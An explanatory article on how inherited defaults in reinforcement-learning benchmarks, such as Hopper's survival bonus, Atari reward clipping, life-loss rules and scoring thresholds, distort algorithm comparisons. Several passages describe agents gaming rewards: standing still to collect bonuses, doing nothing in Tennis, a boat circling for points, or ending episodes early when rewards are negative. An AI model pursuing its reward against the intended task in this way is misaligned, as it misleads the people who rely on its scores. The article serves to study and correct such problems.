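# How default settings in standard AI benchmarks shaped research results

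## What a benchmark fixes before an experiment begins

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is the program it acts in. Researchers compare learning algorithms on benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of environments and a scoring rule that any laboratory can download and run.

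A downloaded environment comes with settings for how much reward each movement earns, what counts as failing, how long an attempt may last and which number goes into the results table. A default is a setting that applies unless the user changes it. An inherited default is one that a study takes from earlier code or papers without testing whether it matters. Defaults save work and make results comparable, but some of them reward behaviour that nobody chose to reward. A comparison between two algorithms may then partly measure which one learns that behaviour sooner.

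### One episode of Hopper

Hopper is a simulated robot with a torso, thigh, lower leg and single foot that moves in two dimensions. *Hopper*, the Farama Foundation's documentation page for the current version, gives the goal as making hops "that move in the forward (right) direction".

An episode, or one attempt at the task, begins with the robot upright and its torso 1.25 metres above the ground, apart from a small random disturbance. The environment sends the agent an observation of eleven numbers, which give the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and the three joints, and the speeds at which all of these and the robot's forward position are changing. The agent returns an action of three numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge. The simulator advances by 0.008 seconds and returns a new observation and a reward. The reward is a single number that combines a fixed bonus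 for staying upright, a bonus for forward speed and a small penalty for effort. Then the cycle repeats.

A Hopper episode can end in two ways. If the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction, the environment counts the robot as fallen and ends the episode immediately. This is termination, an ending caused by the robot's state, after which no reward can follow. If the robot is still up after 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, a time limit ends the episode even though the robot could have kept hopping. Gymnasium, the software library that now includes Hopper, calls this truncation.

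The agent chooses its actions by a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Learning means changing the policy so that it earns a higher return. In the simplest case the return is the plain sum of the rewards in an episode. Many algorithms work with a discounted sum instead, which *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, writes as

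$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action taken at step $t$. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and in Hopper 100 steps last only 0.8 seconds. The value of a state is the expected return for an agent that starts there and follows a given policy.

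### What the end of an episode is worth

Sutton and Barto's chapter uses a convention to apply the infinite discounted sum to episodes that end. When an episode terminates, the agent enters an imaginary absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives a reward of zero at every step. An episode that gives a reward of +1 three times and then stops becomes the endless sequence +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The added zeros don't change the total, with or without discounting, but they make it clear that ending an episode has a value of exactly zero. When an agent can either continue or end the episode, the best choice therefore depends on whether the value of continuing is above or below zero.

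Suppose that every further step would pay the same amount $r$. Carrying on for ever is then worth

$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \cdots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, that comes to 100 when $r$ = 1, so a fall forfeits 100 points, and to −100 when $r$ = −1, so a fall saves 100 points. The fall has no reward or penalty of its own in either case, so whether it helps or hurts the agent depends only on the sign of the reward for ordinary steps. Where rewards vary in sign, ending the episode hurts the agent whenever its expected future return is above zero.

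Setting the value of a terminal state to zero is a choice. An absorbing state that gives a reward of $r_{\text{term}}$ at every step has a value of $r_{\text{term}}/(1-\gamma)$, and *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) starts from this relation to set the terminal value deliberately low.

The same reasoning applies to two of the chapter's exercises, in which a designer adds a constant $c$ to every reward. In a task that never ends, this raises the value of every state by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the best policy doesn't change. In a task with an exit, the gain grows with the number of steps still to come, so a positive constant favours policies that take longer. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, for example, a 5-step route earns −5 and a 20-step route earns −20, so the agent does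 best to hurry. If two points are added to every step, the same routes earn 5 and 20, and the best policy is never to leave. If the maze instead gives one point at the exit and nothing before it, every route that gets out earns the same, and hurrying brings no benefit.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved the point for an idealised general agent that already knows how its environment works. They first showed that, for an agent that maximises value, receiving no further observations is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward. It follows that an agent with non-negative rewards avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as some alternative has positive value, while an agent with negative rewards takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1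 and 0 therefore turns the first agent into the second. These results apply to perfect maximisers, and Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently. A real learner has to reach an ending by chance before it can learn that ending's value.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, reduces the question to a task with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode early. One version gives a reward of +1 per step and the other −1. An algorithm with a built-in tendency to end episodes will do well on the negative version and badly on the positive one, whatever else it has learned, so a good score on either version alone would be little evidence of its ability.

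A step reward can reasonably be positive or negative, depending on the task. The usual reward for a maze is −1 per step because designers want the agent to get out, and the usual reward for balancing a pole is +1 per step because they want the pole to stay up. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) kept the rewards for its landing task at or below zero, giving the reason that episodes in that task generally end in success. Problems arise when somebody carries a sign over from a task it fits to one it doesn't, or when the sign is a by-product of some other decision.

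### The platforms, and three kinds of default

A few platforms recur throughout this literature. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, into reinforcement-learning problems and reported results on 55 of them. MuJoCo is a physics engine that simulates jointed bodies and their contact with the ground, and researchers have built a family of robot tasks on it, including Hopper. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) put Atari games, MuJoCo robots and older toy problems behind a single programming interface and added public scoreboards. Its maintained successor, *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), includes eleven MuJoCo robot environments. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) is a separate collection of tasks built on the same physics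 engine, with uniform rules for rewards and episodes. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, still lists Gym and the Atari environment among the tools of the field.

The Control Suite also has a Hopper task, but it differs from Gymnasium's. It has four controls and fifteen observed numbers, compared with three and eleven in Gymnasium. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the episode continues after a fall, so a robot that topples over can lie on the ground, collect little or no reward, and get up again. In Gymnasium, a fall ends the episode, and the robot loses all the reward it might still have earned. Two papers that both report results "on Hopper" may therefore have studied different tasks.

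The settings in which such environments differ fall into three groups.

**Reward terms** determine the reward an agent receives at each step. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the reward is typically the change in the game's score from one frame to the next, so the game's designers set it decades before researchers used the game to train agents. In Hopper, researchers chose the reward terms, which include a fixed survival bonus for every step without a fall. Gymnasium calls this bonus the healthy reward.

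**Rules for ending episodes** determine when an agent stops collecting reward. A Hopper episode ends when the robot violates limits on height or tilt, or after 1,000 steps. Bellemare and colleagues ended each Atari episode at game over or after 18,000 frames, which is five minutes of play. Gym's original interface reported every ending through a single "done" signal, which Gymnasium later split into termination and truncation. Towers and colleagues note that the standard mathematical description of an environment has no function for ending an episode, and that they include one for practical reasons. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, asks researchers to be more precise about this kind of correspondence between benchmark code and theory.

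**Scoring rules** turn finished episodes into the number that a paper reports, which may differ from what the agent learned to maximise. Agents in the Control Suite train as if the task went on for ever, with later rewards discounted, but the benchmark scores them on their undiscounted total reward over 1,000 steps. Tassa and colleagues describe this score as a proxy. Gym measures learning speed by counting the episodes an agent needs before its average score passes a threshold. Brockman and colleagues write that they chose the threshold for each environment "in an ad-hoc way".

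A scoring rule can decide which method looks best. To combine results across Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues rescaled each score so that 0 and 1 marked the worst and best of a set of very simple agents, then averaged over games. In Zaxxon, the best simple agent they list scored 2 points, and a learning method called LSH scored 3,365. LSH's rescaled score on this game was therefore well over a thousand, while matching the best simple agent would have given it a 1. LSH's average across games was far higher than its competitors', but its median, computed from the same runs, showed no such advantage.

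### What makes an incentive hidden

In three of the Atari games, Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues found that the best-scoring policy was to do nothing. Their learning agents scored lower even after 5,000 episodes of training, because a weak player loses points in these games while a player that never acts stays at zero. Doing nothing therefore works like an absorbing state, which an agent never leaves and where it collects no further reward. Bellemare and colleagues had also noticed that a Tennis agent could prolong a match forever by never serving, and they gave this as the reason for allowing a time cap. The cap ends the match, but an agent that does nothing still scores zero.

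This is a hidden incentive, meaning that a setting rewards behaviour the stated task does not ask for. The task is to play tennis, but the setting rewards staying out of the game. People who read the scores cannot see this, because a table that ranks one agent above another in Tennis appears to compare how well they play. The do-nothing policy served as a null agent, one that lacks the ability under test. Running such an agent and checking its score is a simple way to expose a hidden incentive.

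*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden when the learner, rather than the researcher, behaves as if it were absent. It also defines an incentive as present if a behaviour would raise the score, and as pursued only if a particular learner acts on it. In the paper's experiments, learners given ordinary training did not pursue a payoff that came from influencing future data. When an outer loop repeatedly copied the best-scoring learners, high levels of this unwanted behaviour could appear, although the performance measure had not changed. Two algorithms can therefore respond differently to the same default, and a benchmark will record this as a difference in skill.

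An ordinary bug is different because the program departs from what its developers intended, and everyone agrees on the fix once somebody notices. Earlier versions of Hopper, for example, gave the healthy reward, a survival bonus, even on a step where the robot had already fallen, and version 5 corrected this. Because an episode ends by default on the first such step, the error added only one extra reward per fall. The bonus itself is not a bug, since it works as documented. Checking the code against the documentation cannot determine whether the bonus rewards something undesirable.

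A hidden incentive is also different from a loophole that an agent exploits and its designers already know about. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 cases in which an agent satisfied its objective as written but not as intended. In one, a boat in a racing game circled endlessly to hit the same bonus targets and never finished the race. They argue that within algorithm research such behaviour can count as a success, since the agent found a way to maximise what it was given. That is fair when everyone involved knows that a high score in the boat game does not mean a finished race, but not when readers take the score as evidence of racing ability. The incentive in Tennis has been in print since 2012, so researchers who use the game later can find out about it, but it remains hidden from those who inherit the default without checking.

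Careful design removes some of these incentives in advance. Tassa and colleagues write that it is "surprisingly easy" to create tasks that agents solve by unintended "cheats". They ran a variety of learning agents against every task in the Control Suite and revised each one until they judged its physics stable and non-exploitable. Such testing can reveal only the exploits that agents available at the time can find. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly misspecified task where a poorer one would have stayed closer to the intended behaviour. A default that made no difference to one generation of algorithms can therefore begin to affect the results of a stronger generation, even if the benchmark stays the same.

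## How defaults pass from library to library and paper to paper

As Castro points out, most researchers who train agents on Atari games use the Arcade Learning Environment through a software library that adds its own options. A setting typically starts in an influential paper, where it was often chosen to make one particular algorithm work. Developers then write it into a library, usually in a wrapper, which is code that surrounds an environment and changes the agent's observations, actions or rewards. Other developers copy or alter the wrapper. Researchers later install one of these libraries, run it with its default settings and name only the benchmark in their paper, so readers cannot tell which settings applied.

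### The Atari settings of the DQN paper

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published the Deep Q-Network (DQN), an algorithm that combined reinforcement learning with a deep neural network and reached human-level play in a large share of Atari games. Later researchers adopted the algorithm and much of its experimental setup.

One part of DQN's set-up is the frame skip, the number of screen frames for which the environment repeats each action. Skipping frames gives the agent fewer decisions to make and speeds up training. Bellemare and colleagues had repeated each action for five frames. Mnih and colleagues changed this to four for DQN, and four is now the default in the Arcade Learning Environment, so researchers who use it without the other libraries also get DQN's value.

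The Atari console had no source of randomness. A game always starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same outcome, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. To discourage this, Mnih and colleagues started each episode with a random number of idle actions, up to 30.

They also clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which allowed them to use one learning rate for all the games, even though games differ widely in how many points they award. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), by Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, the first Atari agents instead divided every reward by the size of the first non-zero one. Since Atari scores are whole numbers, clipping turns any gain, whether 1 point or 1,000, into a reward of 1. The agent therefore learns to score as often as it can, regardless of how many points it gains each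 time, while the results table still reports the full points.

The last of these settings is whether losing a life ends a training episode. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and an agent that trains until the game is over may find it hard to learn that losing one is bad. Mnih and colleagues therefore ended training episodes at each lost life, although their evaluation episodes ran for the whole game. Machado and colleagues cite later work in which the training rule harmed performance, and they recommend ending episodes only when the game is over.

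| Setting | First Atari benchmarks | DQN paper (2015) | Library defaults (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per action | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Idle opening moves | none | up to 30 | up to 30 |
| Rewards in training | divided by the first non-zero reward | clipped to [−1, 1] | clipped to [−1, 1] |
| Lost life ends a training episode | no | yes | no in Gymnasium and Dopamine; yes in Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL |

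The later algorithms C51, Rainbow and IQN kept DQN's rule of ending training episodes when the agent lost a life, according to the published settings that Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) listed in *Dopamine*. In their own library, also called Dopamine, they followed Machado and colleagues and turned the rule off. They gave every agent in the library the same default settings, and wrote that they were aiming for consistent values rather than optimal ones.

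In October 2025, Castro compared libraries and found that the option to end an episode when the agent loses a life was off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium, but on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, two popular collections of ready-made learning algorithms. CleanRL uses the wrappers from Stable-Baselines3, so one group's choice accounts for both. The defaults for the idle moves and the clipping are the same in all of these libraries. Eight years after Machado and colleagues advised against ending episodes this way, the default still depended on which library a researcher installed. Two people who train DQN on the same game with default settings can therefore give it different tasks, and Castro found that this option alone can have a large effect on scores.

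Machado and colleagues found that authors reported the frame skip inconsistently and often ignored differences in protocol when they compared results. Protocols also vary beyond the four settings in the table. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) notes that some Atari papers evaluate on 49 games and others on 57, and that some researchers tune their algorithms on the whole suite while others tune them separately for each game.

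The Hopper robot has a similar history. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trace it from a 2011 robotics paper through two reinforcement-learning papers of 2015 and 2016 to Gym. The DeepMind Control Suite's version, in which a fall does not end the episode, builds on the 2016 paper. Voelcker and colleagues tested four algorithms on both versions. The original papers for all four had reported results on Gym's version, the more popular of the two. An algorithm's code must handle early endings explicitly, so a benchmark's rule for ending episodes can become part of that code too. Two of the algorithms, MBPO and ALM, did at least as well as a standard method on Gym's Hopper but earned no reward on the Control Suite's, even after moderate retuning.

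### Why authors keep a default they distrust

Machado and colleagues say that Atari researchers compare results from mismatched protocols partly because experiments require so much computation. By convention, an agent trains for 200 million frames per game, and researchers keep to that length so they can compare their results with DQN's. That is about 38 days of play at the console's normal speed. Dopamine's developers measured speeds between 371 and 800 frames per second on a graphics processor of the time, so a single run would take three to six days. For their own baselines, they ran each agent five times on each of 60 games, which at those speeds would occupy one processor for roughly two and a half to five years per algorithm.

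A researcher who wants to change the frame skip or the rule about lives must either rerun every rival algorithm in the results table or print new numbers beside old ones that came from other settings. Keeping the default avoids both. Published baselines strengthen the incentive to keep it. Castro and colleagues released trained agents and training logs for all 60 games, which saves other laboratories an enormous amount of computing, but only if they run their own agents with the same settings.

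Reviewers add to the pressure. According to Dehghani and colleagues, any machine-learning researcher will sooner or later face the objection that a method was not tested on a certain dataset, or did not set a record there, and researchers learn to make safe choices. They base this on experience, not a count of reviews. They also looked at papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and found that all of them reported results on GLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. This does not establish that reviewers caused the choice, since the researchers may have had no objection to using GLUE.

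Researchers who adopt an established benchmark late also take on its defaults, as happened with GLUE. Seven of its eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which favours designs that process the texts together. Over the years, leading entrants also developed very specific training steps, known as the "standard GLUE tricks". Newcomers commonly copy the code, tuning values and even the trained weights of earlier entries. A new type of model that cannot use these training steps starts at a disadvantage.

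### How far research concentrates on a few benchmarks

The more papers rely on one benchmark, the more results its defaults can affect. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this reliance with records from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. For each of 133 research tasks, such as image generation or face recognition, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for inequality of income. If a task has $n$ datasets, papers use dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses, then

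$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

Koch and colleagues multiply the Gini coefficient by $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one of them. For example, four datasets with 14, 2, 2 and 2 uses have a corrected coefficient of 0.60.

That was also the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, with a weaker rise in language research. Researchers kept creating new datasets but used them less than the established ones. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses.

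In more than half of the research communities that Koch and colleagues studied, at least 57.8% of dataset use involved data originally made for another task. Only 7.49% of image-generation papers used a dataset designed for image generation. Choices made for one problem therefore regularly become the defaults for another, though Koch and colleagues do not regard such borrowing as a fault in itself.

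These figures describe datasets and do not directly measure the settings inside an environment. They also depend on a catalogue compiled by volunteers and keyword searches. Another analysis of Papers With Code, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), also found that use was concentrated in a few datasets. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and in computer vision the top 5% appeared in as many as the rest. Newer datasets do not necessarily displace old ones. In research on algorithmic fairness, *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that eight of the ten most popular datasets were still among the most popular in a sample of 2023 conference papers. The recent Folktables collection had joined the list with 10 uses, but Adult, the older dataset it might have replaced,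 still had 13.

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026), Jiang, Tan and colleagues counted 79 papers from March 2026 alone that reported results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot follows written instructions. They built a small model that cannot read the instructions and instead looks up a learned code for each task. It came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four parts. On RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, which far fewer papers use, the same model fell well short of the best results. Jiang and colleagues audited only five benchmarks, too few to establish that popular benchmarks are generally weaker, but among those five, researchers had concentrated on the ones that failed more checks.

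The audit also found signs that methods had adapted to a preset. In CALVIN, another robot benchmark, the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a range during training, but the released test always starts them in the same positions. Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions from the training range and changed nothing else. The average number of tasks completed, out of five, fell by 0.50, 0.75 and 1.03 for three control policies, with larger drops for the more recent ones.

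### The case for a shared setting, even an arbitrary one

A default frame skip of four is useful even if it is no better than five, because if every laboratory uses it, a difference in frame skip can't explain a gap between two agents' scores. A fixed value also prevents researchers from choosing the one that suits their method. Koch and colleagues mention further benefits of shared benchmarks. Groups with little money can take part because a richer institution has already paid for the data, and a field has to use a benchmark repeatedly before it can tell whether the benchmark measures anything worthwhile.

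Without common settings, results can be hard to compare, as research on satellite imagery shows. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, audited 152 papers on models that learn from such images and found 401 different benchmarks. About 35% of the papers used none of the ten most common. Papers that shared a benchmark could still report different results for the same model. On a test of mapping cashew plantations, a model called CROMA scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another, and the papers do not give enough detail to tell whether they evaluated it in the same way.

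Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which two or more papers reported a result for the same model, benchmark and type of evaluation. In 47 of them, the results differed by at least five points. The median difference was only 0.1 points, but that may be partly because authors copied figures from one another instead of rerunning the evaluation. Corley and colleagues want authors to mark every baseline number as copied or rerun.

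Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, has had similar trouble. Dehghani and colleagues report that papers in this field split the same data differently and use different measures of success, and that in one case changing the measure reversed the ranking of the methods. They argue that under these conditions researchers tend to find an experimental set-up that fits their model, possibly without realising it.

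The argument for a shared default depends on people using it. Atari papers that name the same benchmark may be reporting results on different tasks, because libraries handle the loss of a life differently. Copied numbers may also come from a different task if the environment has since changed. For example, the rewards in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, changed while its name stayed the same.

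Even a shared setting may suit some methods better than others. When Castro and colleagues moved their four agents from the published settings to Dopamine's uniform defaults, the agents' ranking stayed the same in Space Invaders. In Seaquest, IQN took the lead from C51, which had been far ahead under the published settings. Several settings changed at once, so the experiment does not show which mattered.

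Researchers can change a benchmark's defaults and still compare results if someone publishes baselines under the new settings. Machado and colleagues published such baselines when they proposed a new standard for Atari, testing DQN and one other algorithm on 60 games.

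## Survival bonuses and effort penalties in simulated walking

The Farama Foundation documents the default Hopper reward as a sum of three terms. If the torso moves a distance $\Delta x$ in the time $\Delta t$ between two decisions, and the agent applies the torques $a$, the reward for that step is

$$r = 1 + \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2.$$

The 1 is the survival bonus. The middle term is the robot's forward speed in metres per second, which is negative when the robot moves backwards. The last term is the control cost, a penalty for effort. It is the sum of the squared torques multiplied by a small weight.

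Three other walking robots in Gymnasium have rewards of the same form. Walker2d has two legs and, like Hopper, moves in a vertical plane. Ant has four legs, Humanoid has a roughly human body, and both move in three dimensions. The weights below come from the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages. Ant and Humanoid also have a contact cost, a penalty that grows with the square of the external forces on the body, although a bug kept it at zero in version 4 of Humanoid. The last two rows are calculated from the weights and the torque limits.

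| | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on forward speed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Survival bonus per step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Weight on control cost | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weight on contact cost | none | none | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
| Number of torques | 3 | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| Highest control cost per step | 0.003 | 0.006 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Bonus for 1,000 steps upright | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

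The effects of these terms vary widely between robots. Humanoid has to run at 4 metres per second before its reward for speed matches its survival bonus. In Hopper, the effort penalty is almost zero. In Ant, an untrained agent that picks every torque at random between −1 and 1 loses an average of 1.33 points per step to the control cost, which is more than the survival bonus. Unless its random movements carry it forward, it would get a higher total reward by ending the episode early.

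The Ant agent can also avoid the control cost by using less force. A motionless Ant keeps nearly the whole bonus, since the contact cost cannot exceed about 0.04 per step. With all eight joints at half strength, the control cost is 1 point per step, so the robot must travel faster than 1 metre per second to earn more than it would by standing still. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends that people who load their own robot into these environments start with no control cost and raise it as needed. Its example loads a different four-legged robot into Ant and sets the control cost weight to 0.001, one five-hundredth of the default.

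### Where the bonus came from

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced the widely used learning algorithm TRPO, trained a swimming robot with a reward of forward speed minus effort. For Hopper, it added "a bonus of +1 for being in a non-terminal state". According to the caption to its learning curves, Hopper and Walker could earn the equivalent of the bonus without moving forward, by learning to balance. The natural gradient, an older method in the same comparison, never produced a gait that moved either robot forward.

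A second 2015 paper, *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trained a two-legged and a four-legged robot with penalties for effort and hard impacts, and ended the episode when the robot's centre of mass sank too low. It explained that without such a constant, the penalties might lead to a policy that ends episodes as quickly as possible. This is the negative-reward case from the absorbing-state calculation, in which an agent gains by reaching an exit.

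The survival bonuses in that paper were small, 0.2 per step for the two-legged robot and 0.05 for the four-legged one. Gymnasium's Ant is based on the four-legged robot, but its bonus is 1. Staying up was worth as much as moving at 5 centimetres per second in the original task, compared with 1 metre per second in Gymnasium. A bonus large enough to cancel the penalties removes the incentive to fall, and any larger bonus also rewards standing still.

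Hopper's survival bonus has stayed at 1. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the reward as forward speed plus an "alive bonus" of about 1, minus a small control cost.

### Standing still or leaping

Suppose that one Hopper policy stands still for all 1,000 steps of an episode, while another leaps forward at 3 metres per second for 100 steps and then falls. If we ignore the control cost, the standing policy earns only the survival bonus of 1 point per step, for a total of 1,000. The leaping policy earns 3 + 1 = 4 points per step, for a total of 400. Without the bonus, the standing policy would score 0 and the leaping policy would score 300.

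For an agent that maximises the discounted return, with γ = 0.99 and the bonus included, the two policies are worth

$$\text{standing: } \frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99} \approx 100, \qquad \text{leaping: } 4\cdot\frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99} \approx 254.$$

With this discount factor, the leap therefore earns a learner more than standing does, even though standing gets the higher published score, which is the undiscounted total. The value 0.99 is a common default. MushroomRL, another reinforcement-learning library, includes it in its own Hopper environment with the same reward weights.

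Total reward and discounted return favor different policies over a wide range of bonuses. Let $b$ be the bonus, $v$ the leaping speed and $n$ the length of the leap in steps. The leap has the higher total when $b < vn/(1000-n)$, a limit of 0.33 in this example, and the higher discounted return when $b < v(\gamma^{-n}-1)$, a limit of about 5.2. (The second formula ignores the cutoff at step 1,000, since later rewards hardly count at γ = 0.99.) For any bonus between these limits, the leap has the higher discounted return, which the learner optimizes, but the lower total, which the results table reports.

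With a survival bonus of 1, a leaping robot must stay up for more than 250 steps to earn more total reward than it would by standing. It needs to stay up for only 29 steps, or less than a quarter of a second, to earn a higher discounted return.

The bonus changes how poor policies rank against each other, but not which policy is best overall. A robot that kept hopping at 3 metres per second for the whole episode would score 4,000 and rank first on either measure. The documentation lists 3,800 as Hopper's reward threshold. A learning algorithm has to pass through poor policies before it finds good ones, so their ranking can determine where it gets stuck.

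### Random search without the bonus

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, encountered the standing policy while looking for the simplest method that could solve these tasks. Their Augmented Random Search (ARS) multiplies the observation by a matrix of weights to get the action, with no neural network. Hopper needs only 33 weights. To improve the weights, ARS picks a random direction, runs one episode with the weights shifted slightly in that direction and another with the opposite shift, and compares the total rewards. It repeats this for many directions, then moves the weights by an average in which directions that made a larger difference to the reward count more.

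With the default rewards, ARS found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues thought these were probably local optima, policies that no small change can improve. They argued that a learner has to try policies that fall early to discover a gait, and that the survival bonus discourages such policies. If a change in the weights makes a standing Hopper fall at step 100, the Hopper loses 900 points in bonuses, far more than it can gain from a few steps of forward movement.

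The developers of Augmented Random Search (ARS) suspected that designers had added the survival bonus to help stochastic policies, which choose actions partly at random and so keep the robot moving. An ARS policy can hold a pose because it is deterministic, always giving the same action for the same observation.

Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training but evaluated the finished policies with the default rewards, which included it. Each score was an average over 100 episodes. They compared ARS with other researchers' published results, including those for TRPO and for natural gradient methods with simple policies. The table gives the average number of training episodes that the best version of each method needed to reach a set score.

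| Task | Survival bonus | Score to reach | ARS | Natural gradient | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | no | 325 | 100 | 1,450 | not reached |
| HalfCheetah | no | 3,430 | 1,707 | 6,000 | 4,250 |
| Hopper | yes | 3,120 | 1,973 | 8,640 | 10,000 |
| Walker2d | yes | 4,390 | 24,000 | 25,680 | 14,250 |
| Ant | yes | 3,580 | 20,800 | 30,000 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | yes | 6,000 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

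ARS's highest average scores were 3,909 on Hopper, 5,146 on Ant, 11,389 on Walker2d and 11,600 on Humanoid. Mania and colleagues had found no higher published score for Walker2d or Humanoid. These linear policies were therefore expressive enough for the tasks, and a high score alone was not evidence that a deep network had learned something a simpler policy could not.

Mania and colleagues trained ARS with the survival bonus subtracted from the reward, but took the scores of competing methods from earlier papers. They did not retrain the deep methods without the bonus, so it is unclear whether those methods would have improved or failed. Swimmer and HalfCheetah have no bonus to subtract, and ARS reached the required score fastest on both, so the change in reward cannot explain its whole advantage. After ten million steps on HalfCheetah, however, ARS scored 5,024, while Soft Actor-Critic (SAC),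 a deep method, scored about 11,500.

Each ARS figure also came from three runs that used the same three random seeds as the tuning. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. When Mania and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 new seeds, ARS succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. The conference version of the paper, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (2018), concluded that the usual way of assessing performance on these benchmarks is optimistic.

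Comparing ARS with and without the survival bonus best shows the effect of the default. A researcher who had tried random search with the default rewards would have seen robots standing still, and could reasonably have concluded that the method cannot learn to walk.

### Scores that standing still can match

The bonus also affects how to read a published score. Mania and colleagues point out that a Humanoid standing for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 minus a small penalty for effort, and can pass 5,000 by falling forward at the end. Earlier papers had measured learning speed by the number of episodes needed to reach 2,500 or 5,280 on this task. Mania and colleagues did not believe that such thresholds "are meaningful for locomotion", and used 6,000. With the current weights, a Humanoid that stays up for the whole episode reaches 2,500 without moving, 5,280 at about 0.2 metres per second, and 6,000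 at a slow walk of about 0.8 metres per second.

In their own tables, TRPO scored about 1,000 points on Walker2d after one million steps, ARS scored 894, and two other methods scored about 900 and 800. A robot that only kept its balance would earn close to 1,000. The differences between these four methods may therefore come from how long their robots stayed upright, and a ranking based on them would be a poor measure of walking. A fifth method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), scored about 3,500, far more than a robot could earn by standing.

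### Three sizes of bonus

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, varied the bonus directly. They used a two-legged robot similar to Walker2d but built on a different physics engine, Bullet, where the default bonus is also 1. They trained the deep reinforcement learning algorithm TD3 with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, running each setting ten times with a discount factor of 0.99. They scored every policy without the bonus, so that the comparison measured only the rest of the reward.

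The default survival bonus of 1 did much better than either alternative. With no bonus, the robot tended to fall forward, and a basic walking gait was too difficult to find. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step.

These results fit the standing-or-leaping calculation fairly well. With no bonus, falling forward earns reward and standing earns none. At γ = 0.99, the invented leap loses its advantage over standing when the bonus reaches about 5.2, close to the value at which the real robot stopped walking. The match is partly luck, since the leap's speed and length were arbitrary and the robot was different. But the calculation shows why a bonus of 5 can be too much even for a learner that discounts future rewards.

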